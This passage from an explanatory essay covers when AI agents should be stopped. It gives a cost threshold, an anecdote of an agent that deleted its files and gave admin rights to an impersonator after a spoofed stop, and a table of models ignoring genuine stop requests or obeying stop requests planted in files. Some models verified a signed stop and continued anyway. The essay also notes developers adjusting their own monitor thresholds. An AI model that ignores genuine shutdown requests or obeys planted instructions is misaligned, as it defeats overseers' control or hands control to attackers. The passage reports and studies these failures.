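A stop is justified when the probability of danger exceeds C/(C + H), where C is the cost of an unnecessary stop and H is the harm that a necessary stop prevents. If pausing one agent costs £10 and could prevent £10,000 of harm, a 0.1 per cent chance of danger is enough. If the only available stop withdraws the service from every customer at a cost of £1 million, preventing the same harm justifies it only when the probability is above 99 per cent. Narrow stops can therefore have sensitive setpoints, while broad ones need either strong evidence or a much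 larger danger.

An agent that obeys every message to stop is also easy to sabotage. Perez describes one that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's.

Biyani and colleagues measured both kinds of error. They gave models plain-text stop requests during command-line tasks and separately planted a false request in files and data the models read as part of the work. The table shows the results.

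| Model | Failed to comply with a genuine request | Stopped on a planted request |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

The models that followed genuine requests most reliably were also the easiest to fool. The genuine requests carried no proof of who sent them, so some refusals were reasonable. When models could check a digital signature, Fable 5's failures fell from 23 per cent to zero and Qwen's from 47.5 to 11.7 per cent, but some models confirmed the signature and continued anyway. Each model received only 32 planted requests, so small differences in the last column mean little.

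Broad stops can do lasting damage. After the Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010, the US government suspended deepwater drilling for six months. Perez reports that deepwater permits fell by about 71 per cent and that two drilling companies later went bankrupt. The spill probably caused some of this damage, but the losses help explain why companies fight such orders and why officials hesitate to issue them.

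The harm from a false stop is easier to see than the accident a good stop prevents, so people tend to loosen the limits, as train crews did when they switched off their protection systems. Even people with clear instructions to stop often carry on. Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, but according to figures Perez cites, they do so in only about 3 per cent of cases.

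AI developers face the same pressure with fewer outside checks. An American reactor owner needs the NRC's approval to change the operating limits in its licence, but an AI developer can usually adjust its own monitor's threshold. OpenAI did this with the monitor for its long-running model, and outsiders had no published error rates to check the change against.
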